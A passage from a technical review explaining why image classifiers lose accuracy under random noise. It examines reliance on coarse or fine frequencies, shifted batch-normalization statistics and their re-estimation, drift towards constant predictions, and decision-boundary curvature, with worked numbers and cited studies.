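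These results fit the idea that noise training lowers accuracy on fog and low contrast because it makes networks depend on coarse patterns. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained networks with a fixed filter in front that removed either the high or the low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
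|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Filter removes high frequencies | 92.4% | 74.5% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| Filter removes low frequencies | 93.8% | 53.7% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| Noise training | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Removing high frequencies improved accuracy under noise and reduced it under fog and contrast changes, as the explanation predicts. Removing low frequencies reduced accuracy under all three, and most under noise. But the filter that removed fine detail raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, while noise training raised it by 25, so most of the benefit of noise training must come from something other than ignoring the finest detail.

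The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. The filter there kept only 4% of the waves, so it removed about 96% of the energy of white noise. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with the filter on its input still fell from 70.8% on clean images to 49.0% under Gaussian noise, while that of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 44.9%. The flat-boundary formula suggests why the filter helped so little. Only the noise component towards the boundary matters, and the filter leaves the noise in each remaining wave at full strength, so a network that depends on faint coarse patterns will still make errors.

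Frequency also does not predict which training will help against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average power at each frequency as the fog in CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. Fog and random noise can have the same power at every frequency but look very different because their waves line up differently.

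The trade-off between noise and fog can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations used during training, improved accuracy on both. Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture, so the improvement didn't come just from training on the test corruptions.

### Which frequencies matter to newer networks

A later study, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), added noise in narrow frequency bands to ImageNet pictures and tested how well 14 people and 76 networks sorted them into 16 categories. Noise reduced people's accuracy only within a fairly narrow range of frequencies. The range for networks was more than twice as wide, and adversarial training widened it further. People can therefore ignore much of the power in white noise, because it falls at frequencies they don't use. This explanation differs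 somewhat from reliance on fine detail, since a network with a wide range is also vulnerable to noise at coarse frequencies.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The frequency explanation can therefore account for differences between networks at the same σ.

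In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) tried to predict such differences. Luo divided the frequencies into eight bands and removed every possible combination of them from test images. Luo measured a band's importance as the average amount by which including it raised the log-probability of the correct label, and combined the eight values into one score that is higher for networks that depend more on coarse bands. Networks with higher scores changed their predictions less under white noise of σ = 0.1 to 0.2.

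Luo chose the weights in the score because they gave the best correlation with robustness, so the correlation is probably stronger than it would be on a fresh set of networks. Luo also ran an experiment that avoids this problem, training ResNet-18 networks on versions of STL10, a small photograph collection, in which either the low or the high frequencies came from unrelated images. Both networks fitted their training images well, but the one that had to use low frequencies did better on new images and was less affected by noise of σ = 0.1.

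In Luo's comparison, vision transformers relied more on coarse bands than most convolutional networks did, though EfficientNet, also convolutional, came close. Self-attention, the operation that relates image patches to one another, may be part of the reason. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that it weakens high frequencies a little more at each layer. This could help explain why Athreya and Rosen's ViT-B/16 tolerated Gaussian noise better than their ResNet-50, but the ViT's larger training set is an equally good explanation.

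Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up mainly edges. The new network depended less on texture and more on shape than an ordinary ResNet-34, and it resisted high-frequency noise better. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was lower, at 69.7% compared with 73.9%. This kind of trade-off between noise resistance and clean accuracy is expected from the two-wave example, although part of the loss may come from imitating a network that was only 48.4% accurate on its own images.

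*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how faint a pattern InternVL3 vision-language models could detect at each frequency. It then added noise of the same strength to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies to which the models were most sensitive.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found no such dependence. They added low-frequency, high-frequency or unfiltered Gaussian noise to 400 images and asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about the images. About half of the answers changed with each type of noise. They conclude that these models are sensitive to the whole range of frequencies.

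Their definition of a flip, however, is any change from the answer on the clean image, including from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another, so a flip isn't the same as an error. The model was wrong on about 38% of clean images in the main experiments, so many such changes were possible. When Wani and colleagues shifted images sideways by a few pixels, 694 of 27,944 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. These changes largely cancelled out, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

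The 50% figure is surprisingly high, even as a measure of instability, because the noise had a σ of at most 0.063 before filtering. In a separate check on 100 images from another dataset, Gaussian noise flipped only 2.9% of the same model's answers. Wani and colleagues warn against comparing that check directly with their main results, but a gap this large needs explaining. Their formula for the noisy images also shows no rescaling after the filter, so the low-frequency noise may have been much weaker than the unfiltered noise. The InternVL3 experiment is better evidence on which frequencies matter because it held noise strength constant and measured accuracy. Both studies found that noise doesn't have to be fine to do harm.

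### Whether fine detail explains the margin

The flat-boundary explanation attributes noise errors to a small margin but takes that margin as given. Reliance on faint patterns could explain why the margin is small. In the two-wave example, the fine wave reduces the typical margin from 1 to 0.02. With r = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, Φ(−r/σ) is 42%, the same error rate as in the table. The two explanations are therefore compatible.

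Ilyas and colleagues provide good evidence for the first of these steps. They made a substitute for each CIFAR-10 training image by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until it produced nearly the same internal signals in an adversarially trained network as the training image did. The substitutes contain mainly the patterns that this network uses. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the substitutes got 85.4% of normal test images right, and 48.2% after attacks of length up to 0.25. A network trained on the original images got only 4.5% right under the same attacks.

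The substitution procedure itself doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy under attack was only 0.8% when the procedure used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. The patterns in the training images must therefore have a large effect on the margin. These tests used attacks rather than random noise, but the flat-boundary formula implies that a network with larger margins will also make fewer errors under noise.

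It is less clear that the patterns responsible are fine ones. Luo trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with varying amounts of fine detail removed. The more detail the images contained, the faster the network's output could change in response to a small change in the input. A faster change brings the decision boundary closer to the image if the gap between the top two classes' scores stays the same, but Luo didn't measure that gap. The thesis also has a theorem that bounds this rate of change by a sum over frequencies. But those frequencies describe how the output varies as the input moves through image space, not how fine the detail in an image is, so the experiment is better evidence.

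*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured margins by searching for the boundary within one range of frequencies at a time. On a given dataset, networks with different architectures had similar margins at each frequency. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern of margins also reversed, which is strong evidence that the pattern comes from the data. CIFAR-10 showed little reversal because its margins were nearly the same at all frequencies.

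That exception matters because much of the evidence on random noise comes from CIFAR-10. If the boundary is about as close in coarse directions as in fine ones, fine detail can't be the main reason for the small margins on that dataset. Studies of adversarial perturbations lead to a similar conclusion. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over all frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that, for three vision transformers on the same dataset, they did most of their damage through low and middle frequencies.

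The evidence that networks rely on faint patterns is thus stronger than the evidence that these patterns are mostly fine detail. A pattern can be both coarse and faint. For example, if photographs of ships were on average very slightly bluer than photographs of aeroplanes, a network could learn to use the difference, and filtering out all the fine detail would not remove it.

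## Internal signals pushed outside the range seen in training

The last explanation is that noise pushes the signals passed between a network's layers outside the range seen in training. Training on clean photographs adjusts each layer to the signals that earlier layers produce for such photographs. Noise changes the typical size of those signals, so later layers can give wrong answers even if the patterns they need are still present. If this explanation is right, returning the signals to their usual range should restore some accuracy without retraining.

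### How noise shifts a unit's output

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Pixel noise has a mean of zero, so it spreads out the sums in the first layer without changing their average. The ReLU then raises the average output, because it sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones. Suppose a unit's sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over many clean photographs. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or 0.40. If noise adds an independent term with the same distribution, the standard deviation of the sum rises to √2 and the average output rises to 0.56.

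Noise raises the average output of every such unit, whatever its weights, so the shifts can add up when the next layer combines many units. Suppose a unit in the next layer sums 100 of these outputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and the outputs vary independently. On clean photographs, the sum has a mean of 3.99 and a standard deviation of 0.58. On noisy ones, the mean is 5.64 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the mean has moved by 2.8 times the standard deviation on clean photographs. This is an extreme case because all the weights have the same sign. If half of them were −0.1, the shifts would cancel.

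Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep signals in a fixed range during training. For each channel (the outputs of one filter at all positions in the picture), the layer turns a signal z into

γ × (z − m)/s + β,

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. During training, the layer computes m and s from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards it uses stored values from the training set, so that the answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

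The stored mean and standard deviation are those of clean photographs. In the example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer subtracts 3.99 and divides by 0.58. Its output for clean photographs then has a mean of 0, and a ReLU after the layer is positive for half of them. For noisy photographs, the layer's output has a mean of 2.83 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the ReLU is positive for 98% of them and no longer separates one half of the photographs from the other. If the layer used the mean and standard deviation of noisy photographs, the ReLU would again be positive for half of them, but the signal would still contain the noise.

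### Re-estimating the statistics on noisy images

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) made this correction in trained ImageNet networks. They replaced the stored means and variances with values measured on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, separately for each corruption and severity, without changing any weights or using labels.

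With all 50,000 images available for the measurement, the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 62.2. All 25 standard networks tested improved, often by about 10 points. On the three types of noise, the ResNet-50's average error rate fell from 73.3% to 58.4%.

They also ran the test in reverse, giving the ResNet-50 statistics from noisy images, and it misclassified 93.6% of clean photographs, compared with 23.9% normally. The weights and photographs were unchanged, so unsuitable statistics alone can ruin a good classifier. When they mixed all the corruptions and severities before measuring the statistics, the error rate barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%, as we would expect if the method works by removing a shift that many images share.

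In Schneider and colleagues' tests, noise raised the ResNet-50's error rate by 49 points, and re-estimating the means and variances removed 15 of them, or about 30%. They conclude that shifts in means and variances can explain most of the loss of accuracy, but their noise results support a smaller share. Shifted signals could contribute more than 30%, because noise can also change how channels vary together, which a separate mean and variance for each channel can't correct.

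The correction needs several images, because statistics from only a few are unreliable. Using no stored values at all, the ResNet-50 needed about 8 corrupted images to beat its normal score, and it gained little after 32. Schneider and colleagues also tried a weighted average,

m = (N × stored mean + n × measured mean)/(N + n),

with the same formula for the variance. Here n is the number of corrupted images, and N sets how much the stored values count. With N = 16, a single image was enough to improve the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. With N = 1, a single image made it 117.8, worse than AlexNet. Later studies on the corrupted CIFAR datasets commonly use batches of 200, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), which criticizes reliance on batch size as unrealistic.

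Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, ran the same kind of test with 32 images. They also trained networks directly on each corruption to see what accuracy was possible. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images with severity-3 noise.

| Noise | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Trained on this noise |
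|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Shot | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Impulse | 59.2% | 66.4% | 91.5% |

For Gaussian noise, re-estimation closes about half of the gap between the ordinary network and the one trained on noise. For impulse noise it closes about a fifth. In all three cases about 25 points of the gap remain. Lost information can't explain the remainder, because a small network can still recognize about nine in ten of these noisy pictures (last column). Some of the remaining errors probably come from reliance on faint patterns, which re-estimating the statistics can't change.

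Correcting the early layers gives most of the benefit. When Benz and colleagues re-estimated the statistics in only the first third of a ResNet-18, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 73.9% to 83.1%, close to the 84.3% they got by correcting every layer. Correcting only the last third gave 73.5%. This fits the ReLU example, in which a shift that starts near the input changes the signals in all later layers.

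The variance mattered more than the mean on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.3% with new means, to 79.3% with new variances, and only to 73.0% with both. On ImageNet-C, changing either one alone made a ResNet-50 less accurate, while changing both made it more accurate. The CIFAR-10 result may be because 32 small pictures give poor estimates of the means, but Benz and colleagues didn't test this.

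The correction can also reduce accuracy. On pictures with altered brightness, the ResNet-20 in the table scored 90.4% with its stored statistics and 82.6% with the correction.

Shifted statistics may help explain two earlier results. The first is that training on Gaussian noise also helps with other types of noise, as Ford and colleagues saw on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues found that different types of noise change the statistics in similar ways, and they suggest that this is the reason. The second is that adversarially trained ImageNet networks perform poorly on degraded images. Re-estimating the statistics raised the accuracy of one such ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 31.1% to 46.9%, so a large part of its weakness came from a correctable shift.

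When Benz and colleagues re-estimated the statistics on adversarial images, however, the network became less accurate on them. This is a reason to doubt that random noise and adversarial perturbations cause errors in exactly the same way, even if the distances to both kinds of error are related. A mismatch in the statistics adds to the errors under noise, but it doesn't explain why a tiny perturbation can change a label.

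### Networks without batch normalization

Stored statistics can't be the whole cause, because networks without them also make many errors under noise. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes the mean and variance for each image over groups of channels, and another with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that training works without normalization. Their mean corruption errors were 72.4 and 72.0, slightly lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.7 but much higher than the 62.2 it reached after its statistics were re-estimated. Schneider and colleagues infer that signals shift in these networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct because no layer stores it as a separate number.

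More training data can remove the need for the correction. New statistics improved a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, they barely changed its score, from 51.7 to 51.6, and they made a larger version worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The Instagram collection probably contained many poor-quality pictures, so the stored statistics already suited such pictures.

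Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance from the current signals for each patch of the image. It has no stored values to replace, so *Tempora* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt networks during use, leaves re-estimation out of its transformer tests. Layer normalization corrects the overall size of the signals but not a change in their pattern. If noise raises some signals and lowers others in the same way for every image, layer normalization does not remove the shift.

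*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) found a large shift of this kind in ViT-Base, a transformer whose final layer receives 768 numbers for each image. It compared these numbers for each clean image and a version with heavy Gaussian noise (severity 5), using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average similarity was −0.44. Subtracting the average shift of all 50,000 images raised it to 0.51.

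Removing the shift hardly improved accuracy under noise, though. NEO estimates the shift from the average of the test images and subtracts it. On ImageNet-C, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 57.0% to 57.7%, with similar gains for shot and impulse noise. Accuracy under low contrast rose much more, from 32.6% to 58.2%.

The way the final layer computes scores suggests why. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so a shared shift adds a fixed amount to each score. The label changes only if the shift adds more to some scores than to others. The shift from noise apparently adds similar amounts to all the scores, unlike the shift from low contrast. A large shift in a network's signals is therefore not enough to show that the shift causes errors.

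Stronger adaptation helps somewhat more. In *Tempora*, a ViT-B/16 without adaptation got 56.8% of images right under Gaussian noise. Tent, which adjusts the learned numbers γ and β to make the network's answers more confident, reached 60.2%. The best of ten methods reached 63.8%, so more than a third of the answers were still wrong. These methods do more than return signals to their earlier range, so not all of the seven-point gain can count as evidence for the shift explanation.

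Shifts inside a transformer could matter more than the shift at its end. *Mint* (2025) adapts models that combine vision and language. On CIFAR-10-C, adjusting every layer normalization layer in the image network gave 71.0% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for adjusting only the last block and 63.6% for only the first patch layer. These accuracies are averaged over all types of corruption, so they don't isolate the effect of noise. A more direct test would be to restore the average signals seen on clean images, one layer at a time, and count the noise errors that disappear.

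### Predictions under severe noise

Under severe noise, some networks give nearly every picture the same label. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, kept getting "bottle" from AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Shifted signals could explain this. If noise hides the differences between pictures but shifts the signals in the same way each time, the final layer receives nearly the same input for every picture and returns the same label.

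The label should then depend on the network and the type of damage, and it does. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that ResNet-152 also tended to label images "bottle" under noise, but "dog" or "bird" when they shifted the waves that make up each picture out of alignment.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a more orderly outcome. As inputs become less like the training data, the network's output tends towards the constant answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore the picture. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, that answer is a probability of 10% for each class. The paper reports this trend on eight datasets, and one of its examples is a CIFAR-10 network tested on pictures of cars with increasing noise.

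Kang and colleagues traced the trend to the size of the signals. The weights in each layer of a trained network respond strongly to signals in a limited set of directions. Signals from training images mostly follow these directions. Signals from noisy images follow them less closely, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the image. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the best constant answer.

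In the ReLU example, noise increases the sums, and therefore the outputs, of units close to the image. The shrinking happens later in the network, so the two effects are consistent. The shrinking also doesn't require batch normalization, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither.

They also found exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs had larger signals under impulse noise and predicted higher ages as the noise increased. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits also enlarged the signals and moved the output further from the constant answer. An attacker chooses a perturbation in a direction to which the weights respond strongly, whereas random noise usually has only a small component in such directions.

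A network that gives the same output for every image also returns the same label every time, even if it is very unsure. For example, a ten-class network might always give one class a probability of 10.5% and each of the others about 9.9%.

This can't fully reconcile the two sets of results. Geirhos and colleagues assigned a subset of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to their 16 categories, added up the probabilities within each category and took the largest total as the network's answer. Over a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a network that gave all 1,000 classes about the same probability would probably have answered "dog". VGG-16's tendency to answer "dog" under noise may fit this pattern, but the three networks that answered "bottle" must have given the bottle classes more than an even share of the probability. Kang and colleagues tested noise on smaller images, and their ImageNet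 tests used sketches and artistic renditions, so the drift towards a constant answer may be weaker for ImageNet networks under strong noise.

### Networks trained on heavy noise

Networks trained on very noisy images learn a different rule. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced a fraction of the pixels in each training image with random grey values. When 75% of the pixels are replaced, people can hardly recognize the images. Small networks trained on them still correctly classified about 80–90% of clean MNIST digits and 70–80% of clean images in two similar collections, one of clothes and one of Japanese characters.

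They derived the rule that very wide networks follow when p is close to 1. It gives class i the score

(1/d) × x · (x̄ᵢ − x̄),

where x is the test image, x̄ᵢ is the average of the clean training images in class i, and x̄ is the average over all classes. The dot means multiplying matching pixels and adding up the results. The network picks the class with the highest score. This is the same as picking the class whose average image is nearest to x, provided that all the class averages have the same length.

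The derivation starts from a known result about extremely wide networks. If training minimizes the squared error, the output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on how similar the network's response to the test image is to its response to each training image. If the training images are pure noise, none of them is systematically more similar to the test image than any other, so the sum favours no class apart from random fluctuations. If a small share 1 − p of each clean image remains, each label's weight changes in proportion to 1 − p and to the overlap between the clean training image and the test image. Adding up these changes within a class gives the overlap between the test image and the class average. The number of layers and the activation function change only a factor that all classes share.

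The random fluctuations compete with this signal. Tahmassebpur and colleagues find that the signal-to-noise ratio of the scores is proportional to

(1 − p)² × d × N/C,

where N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the ratio to a quarter, which four times as many training images would make up for. In their experiments at p = 0.97, the average outputs of real networks matched the predicted scores almost exactly after they fitted two constants. The networks began to depart from the rule when p fell below about 0.9.

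A network trained on clean images can often barely tell severely noisy images apart, while a network trained on severely noisy images can still classify clean ones. This is expected because noise averages out over thousands of training images but not within a single test image. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues also added noise to the test images, the most accurate networks were those trained on about the same level of noise. This result fits the idea that networks work best on signals within the range covered in training, but it also fits the simpler view that classifying noisy images is a separate skill to learn.

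The rule probably matters much less for ordinary photographs. Digits and clothes are centered and roughly the same size, so the average image of a class still looks like a digit or a shirt. Dogs appear in all positions and against all kinds of backgrounds, so the average of thousands of dog photographs is a nearly uniform blur.

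## Whether decision boundaries are flat enough

The formula μ = Φ(−r/σ) predicts the error rate under noise from the margin alone, but it is exact only if the decision boundary is flat, and the boundaries of neural networks bend. Noise moves an image much further parallel to the boundary than towards it, so a bend that is negligible near the image can greatly change the error rate at the distances noise reaches.

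### What the theorems require

The second theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires the product of the curvature κ and the margin r to be at most 0.2 × m/(ζ₂d), where m is the number of random directions that the perturbation may combine. For fully random noise, m = 1, and ζ₂ is about 1,087 at δ = 0.05. A 224 by 224 colour picture has d = 150,528, so κr must stay below 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. With a margin of 0.233, a ball with a radius of 190 million would have to touch the boundary at every point, on both sides, without crossing it. By comparison, the greatest possible distance between two such pictures, one all black and the other all white, is 388.

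Real boundaries almost certainly break this limit. Many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at angles, and no ball fits on the inside of a sharp corner, which makes κ infinite. The √d law can still hold when the limit is broken, because the theorem's conditions cover several unlikely cases at once. The large ζ₂ allows for a random line that runs almost parallel to the boundary, and κ is determined by the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, even if most of it is nearly flat.

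The experiments in the 2016 paper don't settle whether decision boundaries are flat enough. In the smallest ImageNet subspace tested, where m is about 1,500, the theorem applies if κr is at most 0.0018. For random noise, the limit is about 1.5 million times smaller.

The guarantees also weaken as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, even the guarantee for linear classifiers needs a δ of about 0.00005 to hold with 90% probability. At m = 1, this raises ζ₂ to about a billion, so the upper limit on the distance to the boundary becomes 33,000 × √d margins and the curvature limit falls to about 10⁻¹⁵.

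Franceschi and colleagues closed most of these gaps in 2018. Their two-plane condition applies only at distances the noise can reach, and it treats all wrong labels alike, so the result does not depend on the number of classes. They also tested VGG-19 with purely random noise, which the 2016 table did not include.

For a CIFAR-10 picture with a margin of 0.233 and noise of σ = 0.1, the newer condition allows a curvature of up to about 0.0015, which is about 6,000 times the 2016 limit. A sphere with that curvature would still have a radius of 660, twelve times the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 pictures. These figures assume that the boundary bends equally in every direction and that the two planes lie 10% of the margin to either side of the nearest boundary point. The evidence that networks meet the newer condition is indirect: they tolerate about as much noise as predicted.

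### How small curvatures add up

A short calculation shows why such tiny curvatures matter. Draw a line from the image to the nearest boundary point and measure height along it, so that the boundary starts at height r. The other d − 1 directions run sideways. We can choose them so that the boundary bends separately in each one, with principal curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on. Count a curvature as positive if the boundary curves around the image, like the wall of a ball with the image inside. After sideways moves of t₁, t₂ and so on, the height of the boundary is approximately

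r − ½(κ₁t₁² + κ₂t₂² + …).

Gaussian noise makes each squared move equal to σ² on average. The average height is therefore

r − σ²(d − 1)H/2,

where H is the mean curvature, the average of all the κᵢ. With thousands of directions, the sum varies little from one draw to the next, so the noise meets an almost fixed effective margin.

In CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1 and a curvature of H = 0.01, the boundary comes closer by 0.154. A margin of 0.233 shrinks to about 0.08, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 21%. A sphere with a radius of 100 has the same curvature. A slice of this boundary, plotted in a window one margin wide, would depart from a straight line by 0.0003, about a thousandth of the window's width. Plots in which the boundary looks straight, like those in the 2016 paper, therefore can't show that it is flat enough for its curvature not to matter under random noise.

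If the boundary curves away from the image, noise causes fewer errors than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. The table gives the error rates for a margin of 0.233.

| σ | Flat boundary | Curves around the image (H = 0.01) | Curves away from the image (H = −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002% | 0.005% | under 0.00001% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 21% | 0.006% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 97% | 0.001% |

In the last column, the error rate peaks at about 1 in 13,000, near σ = 0.12, and then falls because the boundary curves away faster than the noise grows. The error rates of real networks keep rising with σ, so their boundaries can't, on average, keep curving away this strongly as the distance from the image increases.

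Only the mean curvature shifts the margin. Suppose half the directions have a curvature of 0.1 and the other half −0.1. These curvatures are ten times as large as those in the table, but they cancel, and the error rate at σ = 0.1 rises only from 1% to 1.5%. Strong curvature in a few directions also has a limited effect. If 100 directions have a curvature of 0.1 and the rest are flat, the margin shrinks by 0.05 and the error rate rises to 3.4%.

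Earlier measurements of noise errors already roughly limit how large H can be. Ford and colleagues found that for most images the nearest error was close to 2.33σ away, the distance a flat boundary predicts, where σ is the noise level that causes 1% errors. A CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.233 and H = 0.01 would reach 1% errors at σ = 0.069, so its nearest error would be 3.4σ away. In a 224 by 224 image, which has many more sideways directions, the same curvature would put the nearest error 14σ away. Most real images are much closer to the flat prediction, so the net curvature over the range of the noise must usually be well below 0.01, and on ImageNet far below it.

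A shift that grows with σ² also fits the result of Han and colleagues, whose flat-boundary predictions were accurate at small σ and got worse as σ grew. But the calculation assumes that the bending at the nearest boundary point stays the same over a sideways distance of 5.5, or 24 margins. If the boundary bends differently further out, even a perfect measurement at the nearest point won't predict the errors.

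### Error rates above 50%

A single flat boundary can't produce an error rate above 50%, yet many networks get most very noisy pictures wrong.

A boundary that curves around the image can exceed this limit, as the 97% in the table shows, because noise in almost any direction then moves the image out of the correct label's region. Several flat boundaries together can also exceed it. If k of them are at right angles to one another, the probability that the label stays correct under very strong noise is only 1/2ᵏ, which is 25% for two boundaries and 0.2% for nine.

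The nine boundaries around a CIFAR-10 picture can't be quite that independent, since they all depend on the score of the correct class. Each boundary is where that score equals a rival's. In a linear classifier, the boundary with class j is perpendicular to w₀ − wⱼ, where w₀ and wⱼ are the weight vectors of the correct class and the rival. If the ten weight vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, the shortest paths from the picture to any two boundaries are 60 degrees apart.

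With all nine boundaries at a distance of 0.233, this arrangement gives an error rate of about 6% at σ = 0.1 and 71% at σ = 0.4, compared with 1% and 28% for one boundary. As σ grows further, every class becomes equally likely and the error rate approaches 90%, which is chance for ten classes. Flat boundaries can therefore explain a fall in accuracy to chance, but this classifier would spread its errors evenly across the other classes and would not label almost every image a bottle.

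The number of boundaries that matter in practice depends on how many other classes are close to an image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports that adversarial training usually makes the mix of nearby wrong labels more even. This happened for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a ResNet-50 and for six of the ten in a larger network. The boundaries of these adversarially trained networks are further from the images, but more of them may contribute to the errors once the noise is strong enough to reach them.

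### Directions in which the boundary bends

The earliest detailed evidence on curvature comes from work on universal perturbations, single small patterns that change a network's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues traced these patterns to directions in which the boundary curves around many images (*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, 2017). A perturbation in such a direction reaches the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat.

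They proved a theorem about this, taking the margin as the unit of length. Suppose that, for almost all images, the boundary has a curvature of at least κ in most directions of one shared subspace with m dimensions. Then there is a vector in that subspace with a length of

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, apart from a further allowance for directions where the curvature is too low. For κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the length is 5.6 margins. On CIFAR-10, a random vector from the whole space typically needs about 55 if the boundary is flat.

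Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in a real network. They took the boundary points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images and computed the Hessian at each one, the table of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends. They averaged these tables and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 new images, the boundary still curved around the image in most of those directions. Random vectors drawn from the subspace changed the label of nearly 85% of new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images.

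One perturbation can also cross the decision boundaries near many different images if those boundaries are flat and face similar directions. Vectors drawn on that basis fooled the network on fewer images than vectors drawn using the boundaries' curvature.

For random noise, the boundary's flatness in other directions matters more. Slices through the boundary in random directions were very flat by comparison, and most principal curvatures were close to zero. Only a small part of ordinary noise lies in a small subspace. For that part to be a fifth as long as the whole noise vector, the subspace would need about 123 of the 3,072 dimensions. A few strongly curved directions can therefore make a network vulnerable to universal perturbations while hardly affecting its errors under noise.

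However, curvatures "close to zero" are not enough to confirm the flat formula, because a curvature of 0.01 in 3,071 directions at once raises the error rate twentyfold. The error rate depends on whether the many small curvatures cancel.

### Which way the boundary curves on average

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* bears on this more directly, because it measures every principal curvature at a boundary point, with its sign. The method subtracts the score of the rival class from that of the correct class to get a function F, which is positive on the image's side and zero on the boundary. In the formulas of the paper's appendix, the curvature in a sideways direction u, with length 1, is

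−(second derivative of F along u) / (length of the gradient of F).

If the correct label fills a ball around the image, F falls faster and faster with distance from the image, so its second derivative is negative and the curvature is positive. Positive curvature therefore means that the boundary curves around the image, as in the calculation above. Standard ReLU networks have no usable second derivatives because their scores are made of linear pieces. The researchers therefore trained networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU, which hardly changed the accuracy.

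Researchers measured the curvature of the decision boundary in a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 50 CIFAR-10 test images and ten boundary points per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary curved more in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. The researchers built the adversarial subspaces from the directions where the boundary is closest. Near images, the mean curvature of the standard network's boundary tended to be negative.

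If the boundary's mean curvature is negative and stays negative further from the image, the effective margin grows with σ, and the network makes fewer errors under noise than the flat formula predicts. Negative mean curvature also fits Ford and colleagues' panda image, where an attack found a point labelled "indri" much closer than the errors under noise implied. An error region that bulges towards the image has a tip close to it but little volume for noise to land in.

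The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper shows the curvatures only in plots. For noise of σ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.233, a mean curvature of just 0.0015 in either direction changes the effective margin by 10%.

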